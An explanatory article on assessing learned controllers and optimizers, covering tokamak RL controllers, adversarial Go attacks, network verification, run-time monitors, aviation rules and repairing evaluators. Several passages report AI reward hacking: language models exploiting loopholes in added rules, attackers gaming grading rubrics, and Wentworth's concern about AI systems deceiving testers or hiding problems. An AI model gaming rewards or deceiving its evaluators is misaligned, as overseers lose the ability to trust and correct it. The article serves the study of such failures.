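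Few products are so easy to measure completely. A digital circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years. That is one reason verification takes chip teams so much time. If the circuit also stores information, its output depends on earlier inputs too.

Reviewers can still learn a lot about a design they don't understand by changing it. They can test copies with slightly different dimensions, because a circuit that stops working when one edge moves slightly won't survive ordinary manufacturing variation. They can also remove parts one at a time and see what changes. Adrian Thompson did this with his tone detector and found odd dependencies, which were a good reason to try the circuit on a second chip even though they didn't explain how it worked.

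An explanation is mainly useful for predicting how a circuit will behave in untested conditions. An engineer who knows why a coil works can estimate how it will behave in a hotter room or next to a different component. Without an explanation, the approval should cover only the tested conditions, and a customer who wants to use the circuit in other conditions has to test it again.

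## Assessing learned controllers, which act after approval

If a bracket holds 15 kilonewtons on the test rig, an identical bracket will hold about the same on the machine. Approving a learned control policy, by contrast, means accepting every action it will produce, including actions in situations that nobody listed. A controller that acts 50 times a second makes 4.32 million decisions a day. If it responds badly to a combination of readings that turns up once in ten million decisions, it will make that mistake every two or three days.

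Test hours still count as evidence under the rule of three, but only for conditions like those tested. Testing the controller in the simulator used to train it gives weaker evidence, because the test repeats the simulator's errors.

### How training rewards errors in the simulator

Engineers often train these controllers by *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error:

1. The simulator starts a run and gives the controller a set of simulated sensor readings.
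2. The controller returns an action, with some random variation so that training covers alternatives.
3. The simulator calculates the next state of the machine, and a reward function scores it.
4. After many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the controller's weights to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely.

The total reward is the proxy. The last step treats all reward alike, whether it came from good control or from an error in the simulator.

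A controller with a single weight, *k*, is enough to show the effect. Suppose a machine drifts off target, and 50 times a second the controller orders a correction of *k* times the deviation. The simulator applies each correction immediately, so

new deviation = (1 − *k*) × deviation

Training will settle on *k* = 1, which removes the whole deviation in one step. But on the real machine each correction responds to a reading that is one step old, so

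new deviation = deviation − *k* × previous deviation

If *k* is 1 and the deviation has been 1 for two steps, it then cycles through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 indefinitely.

| *k* | In the simulator | On the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Deviation shrinks by 30% a step | Deviation dies away |
| 1 | Deviation vanishes in one step | Deviation swings back and forth indefinitely |
| 1.1 | Deviation shrinks by 90% a step | Swings grow about elevenfold in a second |

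The setting with the worst score in the simulator is the only one that works on the machine.

If a controller has more weights, training can also make it steer towards states where the simulator is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from simulated evolution. Virtual swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's simple step-by-step calculation of motion added up and gave them free energy.

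Longer training runs can make it worthwhile to use an exploit that takes many steps to reach. Suppose good control earns 1 point a step, and a simulator error gives 1.5 points a step in one odd state that takes 20 unrewarded steps to reach. In a run of 50 steps, going to that state earns 45 points, while good control earns 50. In a run of 500 steps, going there earns 720 points, while good control earns 500.

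The usual countermeasure is to vary the simulator from run to run. If some runs had included the delay, *k* = 1 would have scored badly in them and training would have produced a gentler setting. But this only covers properties someone thought to vary. The varied simulators in Flynn's study of genetic circuits all left out the load on the cell, and varying a controller's simulator can leave the same kind of gap.

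### How one bad action leads to untested states

A controller's actions partly determine which readings it receives next. Suppose that at each step it has a one in 10,000 chance of taking the machine outside the conditions covered in training, and that it acts badly from then on. In a ten-second run of 500 steps, this has about a 5% chance of happening, and the expected number of bad actions is about 12.

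Engineers could badly underestimate this number if they replayed recorded sensor readings and graded each response separately. A bad action doesn't change the recording, so the next reading is always normal, and the engineers would expect only 0.05 bad actions per run.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010 for controllers trained to copy an expert. Small mistakes can cause a total loss in performance that grows with the square of the length of the run. Reinforcement learning helps because the controller also trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, though only as the simulator represents them.

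Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem. Anyone can understand the single weight in the example above, but whether *k* = 1 is safe depends on the delay in the machine. An engineer who has all the weights of a large network can calculate its action for any set of readings, but has to run the controller with the machine or a good model of it to find out which readings will occur.

### DeepMind's tokamak controller

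The best-known success with this kind of training is in fusion research. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a very hot electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold heat, but any small vertical displacement then grows exponentially unless the magnetic coils push the plasma back.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that set the voltages of all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. The network had 266,280 parameters and took in about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the control targets. DeepMind trained it entirely in simulation, usually for one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of the simulator, and the team did not retune it on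 the real machine.

The team limited the controller in several ways:

- A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset moment, when the network took over.
- Training stopped a simulated run, with a large penalty, if the controller broke an operating limit or entered a region that the simulator was known to represent poorly.
- The simulator included delays, noise and voltage offsets measured on the real equipment. It also varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile over ranges taken from earlier experiments.
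- TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. In some experiments the team penalized currents near zero, and the controller learned to push the current through zero with a higher voltage.

The penalty for entering badly modelled regions directly discourages the controller from exploiting simulator errors, but only in regions that engineers already know are badly modelled. Penalties also only discourage violations during training and can't block them on the machine.

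In the first full test, the team wanted to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres, though the reconstruction used to locate the edge is accurate only to about a centimetre. Other controllers produced several unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The controller for the most stretched plasma kept it stable even though a displacement would have grown by about 15% between one decision and the next.

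Some results were less accurate. In a "snowflake" shape, which spreads the plasma's exhaust over several places, the error in two key points was 3.7 centimetres. Some quantities also settled slightly off target.

One controller's objective was only to hold the plasma's position and current. It made this easier by making the plasma less stretched, which removed the instability. This was a good solution to the task as written, but it would have been proxy gaming if the team had needed a stretched plasma and forgotten to specify it.

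TCV is also a favorable case for testing before use, because its tests lasted about a second and engineers could study the record of each one before running the next. But a power plant whose controller made decisions at the same rate, 10,000 a second, would need 864 million a day.

### Tokamak controllers since 2022

A year later, DeepMind and its partners acknowledged that the method still had "significant drawbacks" compared with conventional control. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) changed the network and training procedure and tested the new controllers on TCV.

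More recent work on other machines shows how controllers behave outside their training conditions. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of four controllers on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Each controller commanded 18 coils 4,000 times a second and reached its targets from the first discharge without retuning. The team could switch the controllers on towards the end of a discharge to avoid disturbing other experiments.

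The first two controllers had trained on simulated plasmas that cooled during every run, because the simulator left out external heating. On the real machine they were most accurate with little heating, and their errors grew as heating raised the plasma's pressure. In one discharge the controller kept the plasma centred, but the outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. The total coil current was about 15% too low for a plasma at that pressure.

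For the next two controllers, the team kept the pressure constant within each simulated run and varied it from run to run. Heating then had no visible effect on accuracy. One of these controllers kept the average error in the plasma's shape under 1.2 centimetres in most of 11 discharges. But the vertical position of one key point, near the bottom of the plasma, was still off by about 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this remaining mismatch between simulation and hardware to the current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training.

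ENN, a Chinese energy company, has tested two kinds of learned controller on its EXL-50U tokamak. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on a simplified model, which treats the plasma as a rigid object. The controller held the plasma's current and horizontal position for up to 650 milliseconds. Its network was too slow for the coils that correct fast vertical movements, so the team left those coils to a conventional controller.

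In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a neural network control the plasma's vertical position during a preset time window. They report stable control in more than ten discharges. In seven of these, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the conventional controller with the first 100 milliseconds under the network. Average errors were typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the network used less voltage in all seven.

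The comparison covered only the steady part of each discharge. In one discharge that Xing and colleagues describe in detail, the network stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current fell. The plasma drifted and began to swing more widely. The network's weights had not changed, but the machine no longer behaved like the model used in training. In simulation, a version of the controller had worked on models of four different discharges without retuning.

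Conventional control also fails at times. In an earlier series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control caused most of those. A learned controller could therefore be an improvement even with some weaknesses, provided engineers know when to switch it off.

Engineers can avoid a simulator's errors by training controllers on records of past discharges. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) takes this approach to controlling plasma rotation and reports an experiment on DIII-D. But Degrave and colleagues doubted that TCV's records were varied enough to train their controllers, and pointed out that few or no records exist for a new plasma shape.

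### Reliable weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

A controller trained in a perfect simulator can still have serious weaknesses. The board game Go has exact rules, so a program that trains by playing against itself has no gap between simulation and reality. KataGo, one of the strongest such programs, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of the games. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

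The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so checking one program against another might not have exposed the weakness. Human experts could learn the attack and win with it consistently without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such games. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each time training a new opponent against the defended program.

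| Defence | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that illustrate the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A new program with a different kind of network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks their developers already knew about. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

A tokamak has no opponent looking for its controller's weaknesses, so the win rates don't predict how often an industrial controller will fail. But the studies do show that a controller with an excellent average can still fail nearly every time a particular kind of situation arises. A controller that makes millions of decisions a day may reach such a situation by chance. One exposed to the public, such as a vehicle's, may also encounter people who try to create one.

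### Proving properties of small networks

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network will never give a certain response. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises whether to turn left or right, and how sharply. The original design looks up its advice in tables that take up more than two gigabytes. Researchers compressed these into 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes.

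In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never reports that there is no conflict. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied and for every combination of inputs in the specified range, which no number of test flights could do.

Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to linear equations that a solver can check. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, ways to set the units, so the method splits the problem into cases only where it has to. Even so, some proofs took many hours, and a few attempts ran out of time. The method also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers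 planned to retrain the network.

These proofs cover only the properties that someone has thought to write down, so they can't reveal other dangers. Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so a series of acceptable turns could still end in a collision. To rule that out, engineers also need a model of how both aircraft move, and the proof depends on that model. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network can violate a proven property because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds its numbers.

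Size is another obstacle. The TCV controller has about 20 times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network and takes in about 90 measurements instead of five. Later tools handle much larger networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to a given input won't change the output much. The industry standard for ACAS Xu still uses the tables.

### Searching for failures and setting operating limits

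If nobody can prove a controller safe, engineers can search for ways to make it fail. If a controller fails in one of every million random simulated flights, running 10,000 of them gives only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A guided search changes the wind, the sensor noise or the other aircraft's movements, and keeps the changes that bring the flight closer to an accident. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used their version, *adaptive stress testing*, to find near-collisions in simulations of a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu.

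The Go attacks are good evidence for this approach, since training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo exposed a weakness that ordinary play had missed. But a failure search is also a narrow optimizer, so it can exploit the simulator's errors and return accidents that couldn't happen in reality. Engineers have to confirm each failure with better evidence before they change the controller. A search that finds nothing may simply have been too short or have varied the wrong things. As with the Go programs, engineers also need to run a new search after every repair.

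*Operating limits* restrict the conditions under which the controller may act. Subbotin and colleagues suggest strictly defining the normal range of a future fusion plant and "considering everything outside it as a failure mode", so that leaving the range would activate the plant's protection systems. On EXL-50U, a rule that took control back from the network when the plasma current began to fall would have done so before the network's accuracy dropped.

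These limits work best when engineers know what the training covered and can measure the same quantities during operation. A separate limit on each measurement may not be enough, because it can allow combinations that training never covered. For example, if a drone trained only at low speed near the ground and at high speed far above it, flying fast near the ground would still be within both the speed and height limits. Engineers also have to decide what will control the machine when the learned controller has to stop.

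### What a takeover boundary assumes

One answer is to keep a simpler controller ready. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks its state. If the machine gets too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers understand well. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes a similar arrangement for aircraft called *run-time assurance*.

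This is attractive for learned controllers because engineers don't have to predict everything the network might do. They do have to put the boundary in the right place. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at speed *v*, the backup takes a time *t* to engage, and the brakes then slow the vehicle at a rate *a*. The monitor has to switch while the distance to the wall is still at least

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

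The vehicle needs 11 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If everything is as assumed, it stops just at the wall. The table shows what happens if one assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | What is true | Speed on hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² | They manage only 3 m/s² on a wet floor | 6.3 m/s |
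| The speed sensor is accurate | It reads 9 m/s at a true speed of 10 | 4.5 m/s |
| The backup engages in 0.1 seconds | It takes 0.2 seconds | 3.2 m/s |

Moving the boundary out to 18 metres would cover any one of these errors, but weak brakes and a slow takeover together would need 18.7 metres. In a 30-metre corridor, the backup would also control most of the approach, so the company would get little benefit from the learned controller.

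A learned controller can also use up the margin. If its training rewards speed and doesn't penalize takeovers, the controller will tend to run close to the boundary, much as an optimizer removes metal until only the required safety factor is left. The backup then has to take over routinely instead of in rare emergencies. The monitor also needs its own sensors, because otherwise one faulty speed reading could mislead both the controller and the monitor.

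Fast instabilities leave very little room for a boundary at which a monitor switches to a backup controller. In TCV's most stretched plasma, a displacement would have grown about fourfold in a millisecond. If the backup could recover from a displacement of 2 centimetres and took a millisecond to engage, the monitor would have to switch at half a centimetre. The plasma's shape was typically off by 1.6 centimetres in that experiment, so a monitor might not reliably distinguish an emergency from normal control.

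The boundary also assumes that the monitor can recognize danger and that intervening is safer than doing nothing. Both assumptions failed in a more recent experiment on TCV. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used a network that only suggests coil currents, while conventional controllers operate the hardware. They chose this arrangement partly because it allows for a machine-protection layer.

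In one discharge, an alarm correctly triggered an early shutdown, and the controllers began smoothly reducing the plasma current. TCV's protection system mistook the rapid fall in current for a disruption and disabled some of the hardware, which caused a real one. Its rule had presumably worked when planned shutdowns were slower. Engineers therefore need to test the monitor on unusual but safe behaviour as well as on real emergencies. They also need to test the backup from states along the boundary, including the worst ones the learned controller can produce, and not only from calm conditions.

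### Where aviation rules stand in late 2026

In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk. Somebody can verify the brackets an optimizer proposes, but nobody can verify each of a controller's actions before it takes effect.

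EASA sorts AI systems into levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems may act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A controller that acts too fast for a pilot to correct would probably belong in Level 3.

The formal rules haven't reached that level yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It is meant to prepare the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2 and covers systems that learn from data, including by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to different areas of aviation.

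EASA's guidance has gone further than its proposed rules. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. The public could comment until 12 August. A company that wants approval for a controller like TCV's can therefore read EASA's current thinking, but only in draft. In its September paper, which suggests what evidence regulators might ask for, EASA says applicants should define where the system will operate and what it must not do, test it in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and explain how they will detect worsening performance in service. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

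The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first examined why engineers can't rely on the existing standards for AI (SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*). Its machine learning standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

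A frozen controller doesn't fit that page's claim that AI systems, unlike other aircraft software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The controller at TCV used random variation only in training, and on the machine it always gave the same output for the same inputs. Its behaviour was hard to certify because there were too many possible inputs to check, even if engineers could repeat every test exactly.

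The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and recommends starting with lower-risk applications. An assessor can keep relying on test results for a controller that has stopped learning, but results for one that keeps learning may no longer apply as it changes. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't set out how a manufacturer can get a learned flight controller approved.

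Until more specific rules exist, run-time assurance may be the most practical route for manufacturers. Engineers can develop the monitor and the backup under existing software standards, as long as neither contains a learned network. Approval then depends mostly on showing that the monitor will switch to the backup in time and that the backup can recover the aircraft from any state the learned controller leaves it in.

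## Correcting the evaluator after a failure and checking the correction

When a design fails a test, engineers can reject it and repair the evaluator that gave it a high score. Rejecting the design alone protects the people who would have used it, but leaves an error in the evaluator that will favour similar designs in the next search.

Rejecting flawed designs without correcting the evaluator can increase the number of hidden flaws. Suppose an optimizer delivers 100 designs, of which 60 are sound, 30 have a flaw that inspectors notice and 10 have a flaw that they miss. The inspectors reject the 30, and the team reruns the optimizer until it has 100 designs that pass. If the new designs have the same mix, the final 100 will include about 14 with a hidden flaw instead of 10.

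A rule against the visible symptom has a similar weakness. If engineers require ShapeBench's estate cars to have at least 10 centimetres of ground clearance, the optimizer may return cars with exactly 10 centimetres. These cars would look more normal, but the network's drag predictions for them could be just as wrong.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports this pattern in language models trained in simulated settings such as drug patents and credit cards. The researchers kept adding rules to close the loopholes the models exploited. Over 100 rounds, scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many rules banned a visible feature of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, so later exploits often used the same mechanism in a subtler form. A program that adjusts the dimensions of a car can't adapt to the wording of a rule as a language model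 can, but its designs can still end up just inside a limit.

Removing the cause of an exploit works better than restricting the behavior it produces. The simulated swimmers gained free energy by twitching. A speed limit would have let them keep twitching just below the limit, whereas calculating their motion more accurately removes the free energy. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, once researchers had patched such exploits, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) warns that a patch may lead to a different exploit that needs its own patch.

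### Repairing a stress model for power modules

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) documents a repair in unusual detail. The product is a power module, which switches large currents in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters. Its chips sit on a ceramic plate with copper on both faces. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so manufacturing bends the module, strains its solder and puts the brittle ceramic under tension. Yeh's optimizers chose three layer thicknesses and one of four ceramics to reduce all three effects.

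A finite-element simulation of the manufacturing process took about 2.9 hours per design. Yeh simulated 60 designs, trained surrogate models on 48 of them and kept 12 for testing. The optimizers used the surrogates to search for designs, and Yeh then ran the full simulation on the ones they favoured.

The surrogate for bending was accurate to within 1.1% on these designs, but the one for ceramic stress was much too optimistic. To correct this, Yeh twice added newly simulated designs to the training data, retrained the surrogates and searched again, using 13 new designs in the first round and eight more in the second.

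| Designs checked | Stress error before repair | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted stress | 26% too low | 10% too low | 10% too low |
| Best balance of the three goals | 13% to 17% too low | 1% too low to 3% too high | Not checked |
| Four designs outside the training data | 14.0% on average | 6.7% on average | Now in the training data |

The first two rows are a demanding check because each new search could find new errors in the retrained surrogate. The worst errors were at the edges of the design space, where the original simulations were sparse. About 82% of one optimizer's best designs had at least one thickness at or very near its limit. The results on the 12 test designs were already a warning, since the stress surrogate explained only about 31% of the variation among them, compared with 99% for bending.

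However, the repair didn't lead to a better design for ceramic stress. The lowest stress among the original 60 designs was 10.55 megapascals. Before the repair, the optimizers' best design had a predicted stress of about 9.6, which would have been a 9% improvement, but the full simulation gave 12.9. After two rounds, the prediction was a more realistic 11.6, but the simulated stress of the best design was still 12.9. The search had passed over a design in the original database with much lower stress, presumably because the surrogate now overestimated that design's stress.

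A repair can reduce overstatement without reducing regret, the performance lost by choosing the wrong design. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) measures both the repaired surrogate's average error on a hidden sample and the regret from choosing the design it rates best.

The full simulation also had errors. Yeh averages stress over a layer of ceramic 0.1 millimetres deep. The simulation calculates stress only at certain points inside each mesh cell, so changing the mesh moves some of those points into or out of the layer. When Yeh repeated four simulations on a finer mesh, the changes in stress ranged from −16% to +15%. The surrogate's remaining 10% error is within that range, so some of it may come from the mesh. Defining the layer more consistently made the changes less erratic, but three of the four designs still had a bias of 7.5% to 10.3%.

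Yeh therefore calls the stress results indicative. The repair brought the surrogate closer to the simulation, but nobody built the optimized modules, so it is unknown whether the surrogate also came closer to a real module.

Yeh also tried to correct the simulation itself, using measurements of how much a real module bent at three stages of manufacturing. An early version was wrong by 14%, 33% and 17.5% at those stages. Yeh tuned two uncertain quantities to fit the first two stages, which reduced the errors there to about 11% and 18.5%. But the error at the third stage, whose measurement Yeh had held back from the tuning, rose to 25%. Yeh discarded the change, which would have looked like an improvement without the third measurement.

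Some methods concentrate on the evaluator's accuracy where it matters for the design, because the evaluator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. For a simulated hypersonic vehicle, *Sensitivity-Driven Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Simulation and Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2025) added data where surrogate errors would most affect the solution. This worked better than sampling at random or where the surrogate's own error was largest. The method in *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026) always runs the full simulation on the design it returns, even if the surrogate scored that design during the search.

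### Checking doubtful predictions during the search

Engineers can also leave the surrogate as it is and change how the search uses it. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* for patterned metal surfaces that block or transmit radio waves between 20 and 30 gigahertz. Each pattern is an 18-by-18 grid in which every square either has metal or doesn't. Symmetry leaves 45 squares to choose freely, which allows about 35 trillion patterns. The team spent about two months simulating 10,000 random patterns and trained a neural network on most of them.

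The network predicts how much of a wave the surface reflects and transmits. Each quantity is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. If *R* is the reflection and *T* the transmission, then physics requires that

1 + Re(*R*) = Re(*T*) and Im(*R*) = Im(*T*)

Suppose the network predicts real parts of −0.3 for reflection and 0.6 for transmission. A reflection of −0.3 requires a transmission of 0.7, so at least one prediction is wrong. Xue and colleagues add up the violations of both equations and use the total as a measure of uncertainty. On test designs, this total predicted the network's errors about as well as disagreement among ten separately trained networks did, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. But a prediction can satisfy both equations and still be wrong. Predictions of −0.5 and 0.5 would pass even if the true values were −0.3 and 0.7.

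The team ran each version of the search 100 times and counted the runs that found at least one acceptable design according to a detailed electromagnetic solver. The table shows results for the harder of the two targets, a surface that blocks a band of frequencies.

| How the search chose designs | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original search, network only | 10% |
| Network only, without a shared "best so far" | 28% |
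| Physics-based uncertainty only | 23% |
| Physics-based uncertainty, with solver checks during the search | 45% |
| Disagreement among ten networks, with solver checks during the search | 52% |
| Solver used for every candidate | 79% |

In the original search, every candidate moved partly towards the best design found so far, so one false prediction could pull them all in the wrong direction. Removing that shared influence helped, but adding physics-based uncertainty alone brought no further gain. The search improved more when the solver checked one candidate in each round and its results guided the next round. The search then moved towards designs that the solver had rated well, or towards designs where the network was most uncertain if two rounds had brought no improvement.

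The paper's headline claimed increase, from under 10% to over 50%, fits the version with ten networks. The physics-based version reached 45% but took 158 seconds per run, compared with 444 for the ten-network version and 1,419 when the solver was used for every candidate. On the easier target, both versions with solver checks succeeded in every run.

Xue and colleagues don't report a version with solver checks but no uncertainty measure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from the uncertainty measure. The solver is also a simulation, and its checks can't correct an error it shares with the network's training data.

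### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

After several repairs, a team needs to know whether it is running out of failures to fix. One tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. It uses the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next failure is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total failures

If a team has recorded 200 failures and 12 kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate comes from comparing each recorded failure with the other 199. Exactly 12 have no match, so each of those would have looked new if it had come last.

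Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* quotes Good's 1953 version, which was about the chance of finding a new species. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the idea to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The "species" are paths through the program's code. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path fell from seven in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

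The 6% estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the optimizer's search kept producing the same mix of designs, repairing every known kind of failure would remove about 94% of failures. But a repair changes which designs the search finds, so the estimate may not hold afterward.

Suppose honest designs score at most 7, one exploit scores 8 and another scores 9. A good optimizer ends all of its first 200 searches at the exploit that scores 9. No kind of failure has occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. But once engineers fix the fault that allowed this exploit, the next 200 searches will all end at the exploit that scores 8.

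Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found a related problem with fuzzing tools that build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the tool collects these inputs. They call this *adaptive bias*, and found that standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk. A tester who relies on those estimates to decide when to stop might need to run the tests for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

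The estimate can also be too high if one event reveals many connected faults. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a program whose 100th test reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by 100 tests gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Counting the tests that reach such elements gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. If ten parts break in a crash test because of one bad weld, an engineer should likewise record one kind of failure, not ten.

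A team can make the estimate more meaningful by freezing the repaired evaluator and running many searches from different random starting points. Suppose it runs 60 searches, checks all the winners independently and finds three kinds of failure that each occurred once. The chance that another search would reveal a new kind is about 3/60, or 5%. Even if all 60 winners are sound, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 5%, by the rule of three. Both results apply only to that version of the evaluator, so the team has to repeat the searches and checks after another repair.

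Experiments with other kinds of optimizer show why a new search is necessary. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repaired the written rubrics used to grade language models' answers. After the first patch, an automated attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. Even so, the repairs raised the share of tasks on which honest answers came out ahead from 0.1% to 33%.

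*P2Patch* (2026) uses a similar loop to repair security holes in software. An attacker tries to get around each patch, for up to a fixed number of rounds. A way around the patch may still exist even if the attacker finds none within its budget, so the final patch must also be checked with tests that weren't used to build it.

Engineering repairs may converge sooner, because a module with three thicknesses and a choice of ceramic leaves less room for exploits than a rubric or program does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that a search has more mechanisms to exploit when it can produce flexible outputs such as programs. But a small design space does not guarantee convergence. The optimizer for the blended-wing aircraft moved from one implausible extreme to another.

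### When iteration hides the problem

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth gives an example of how correction can hide problems. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, which they can do by fixing faults or by making the program fail silently. As silent failures become more common, the error count falls, but customers gain nothing and nobody works on the hidden faults.

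Wentworth worries that AI developers will do the same. They may notice a problem and train the system until they no longer see it, without removing its cause. He mainly criticises training AI systems on people's ratings of their behaviour, which can favour whatever the raters overlook.

He also considers the objection that organizations have always had incentives to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that hidden problems often emerge through disasters, but twentieth-century organizations weren't capable of a disaster large enough to kill everyone. For an ordinary engineering product, that answer is partly reassuring, since people can often learn from a failure whose damage is limited.

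Narrow optimizers can hide problems if inspection results influence the search, inspectors look for a sign of failure instead of the failure itself, and a design can fail without showing that sign. Suppose engineers penalize a machine's controller for vibration at one sensor. Training might reduce the vibration or shift it to a part of the machine without a sensor. Both outcomes avoid the penalty and look like the same improvement to the engineers.

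Physical tests prevent problem-hiding only for failures they can produce. A bracket that can bear only 12 kilonewtons will break on a rig that pulls with 15, however sound it looks and however many earlier versions the team has rejected. But a one-day pull test can't produce slow fatigue, so that weakness could stay hidden.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to Wentworth, but it concerns general AI. It imagines a system of roughly human-level intelligence that was trained imperfectly but mostly accepts correction from people, and considers whether a very careful team could improve it step by step until it accepted correction reliably. The reply agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, but denies that anyone can know this in advance.

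The reply groups Wentworth's concerns into three risks. As a rough guess, it gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. Treating these as independent gives a chance of success of

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

This is explicitly speculative, and the figure can't be applied to a program that designs brackets, because such a program won't suddenly become more intelligent or try to deceive its testers. Confusion about the goal still matters, because engineers can measure the wrong property for any optimizer.

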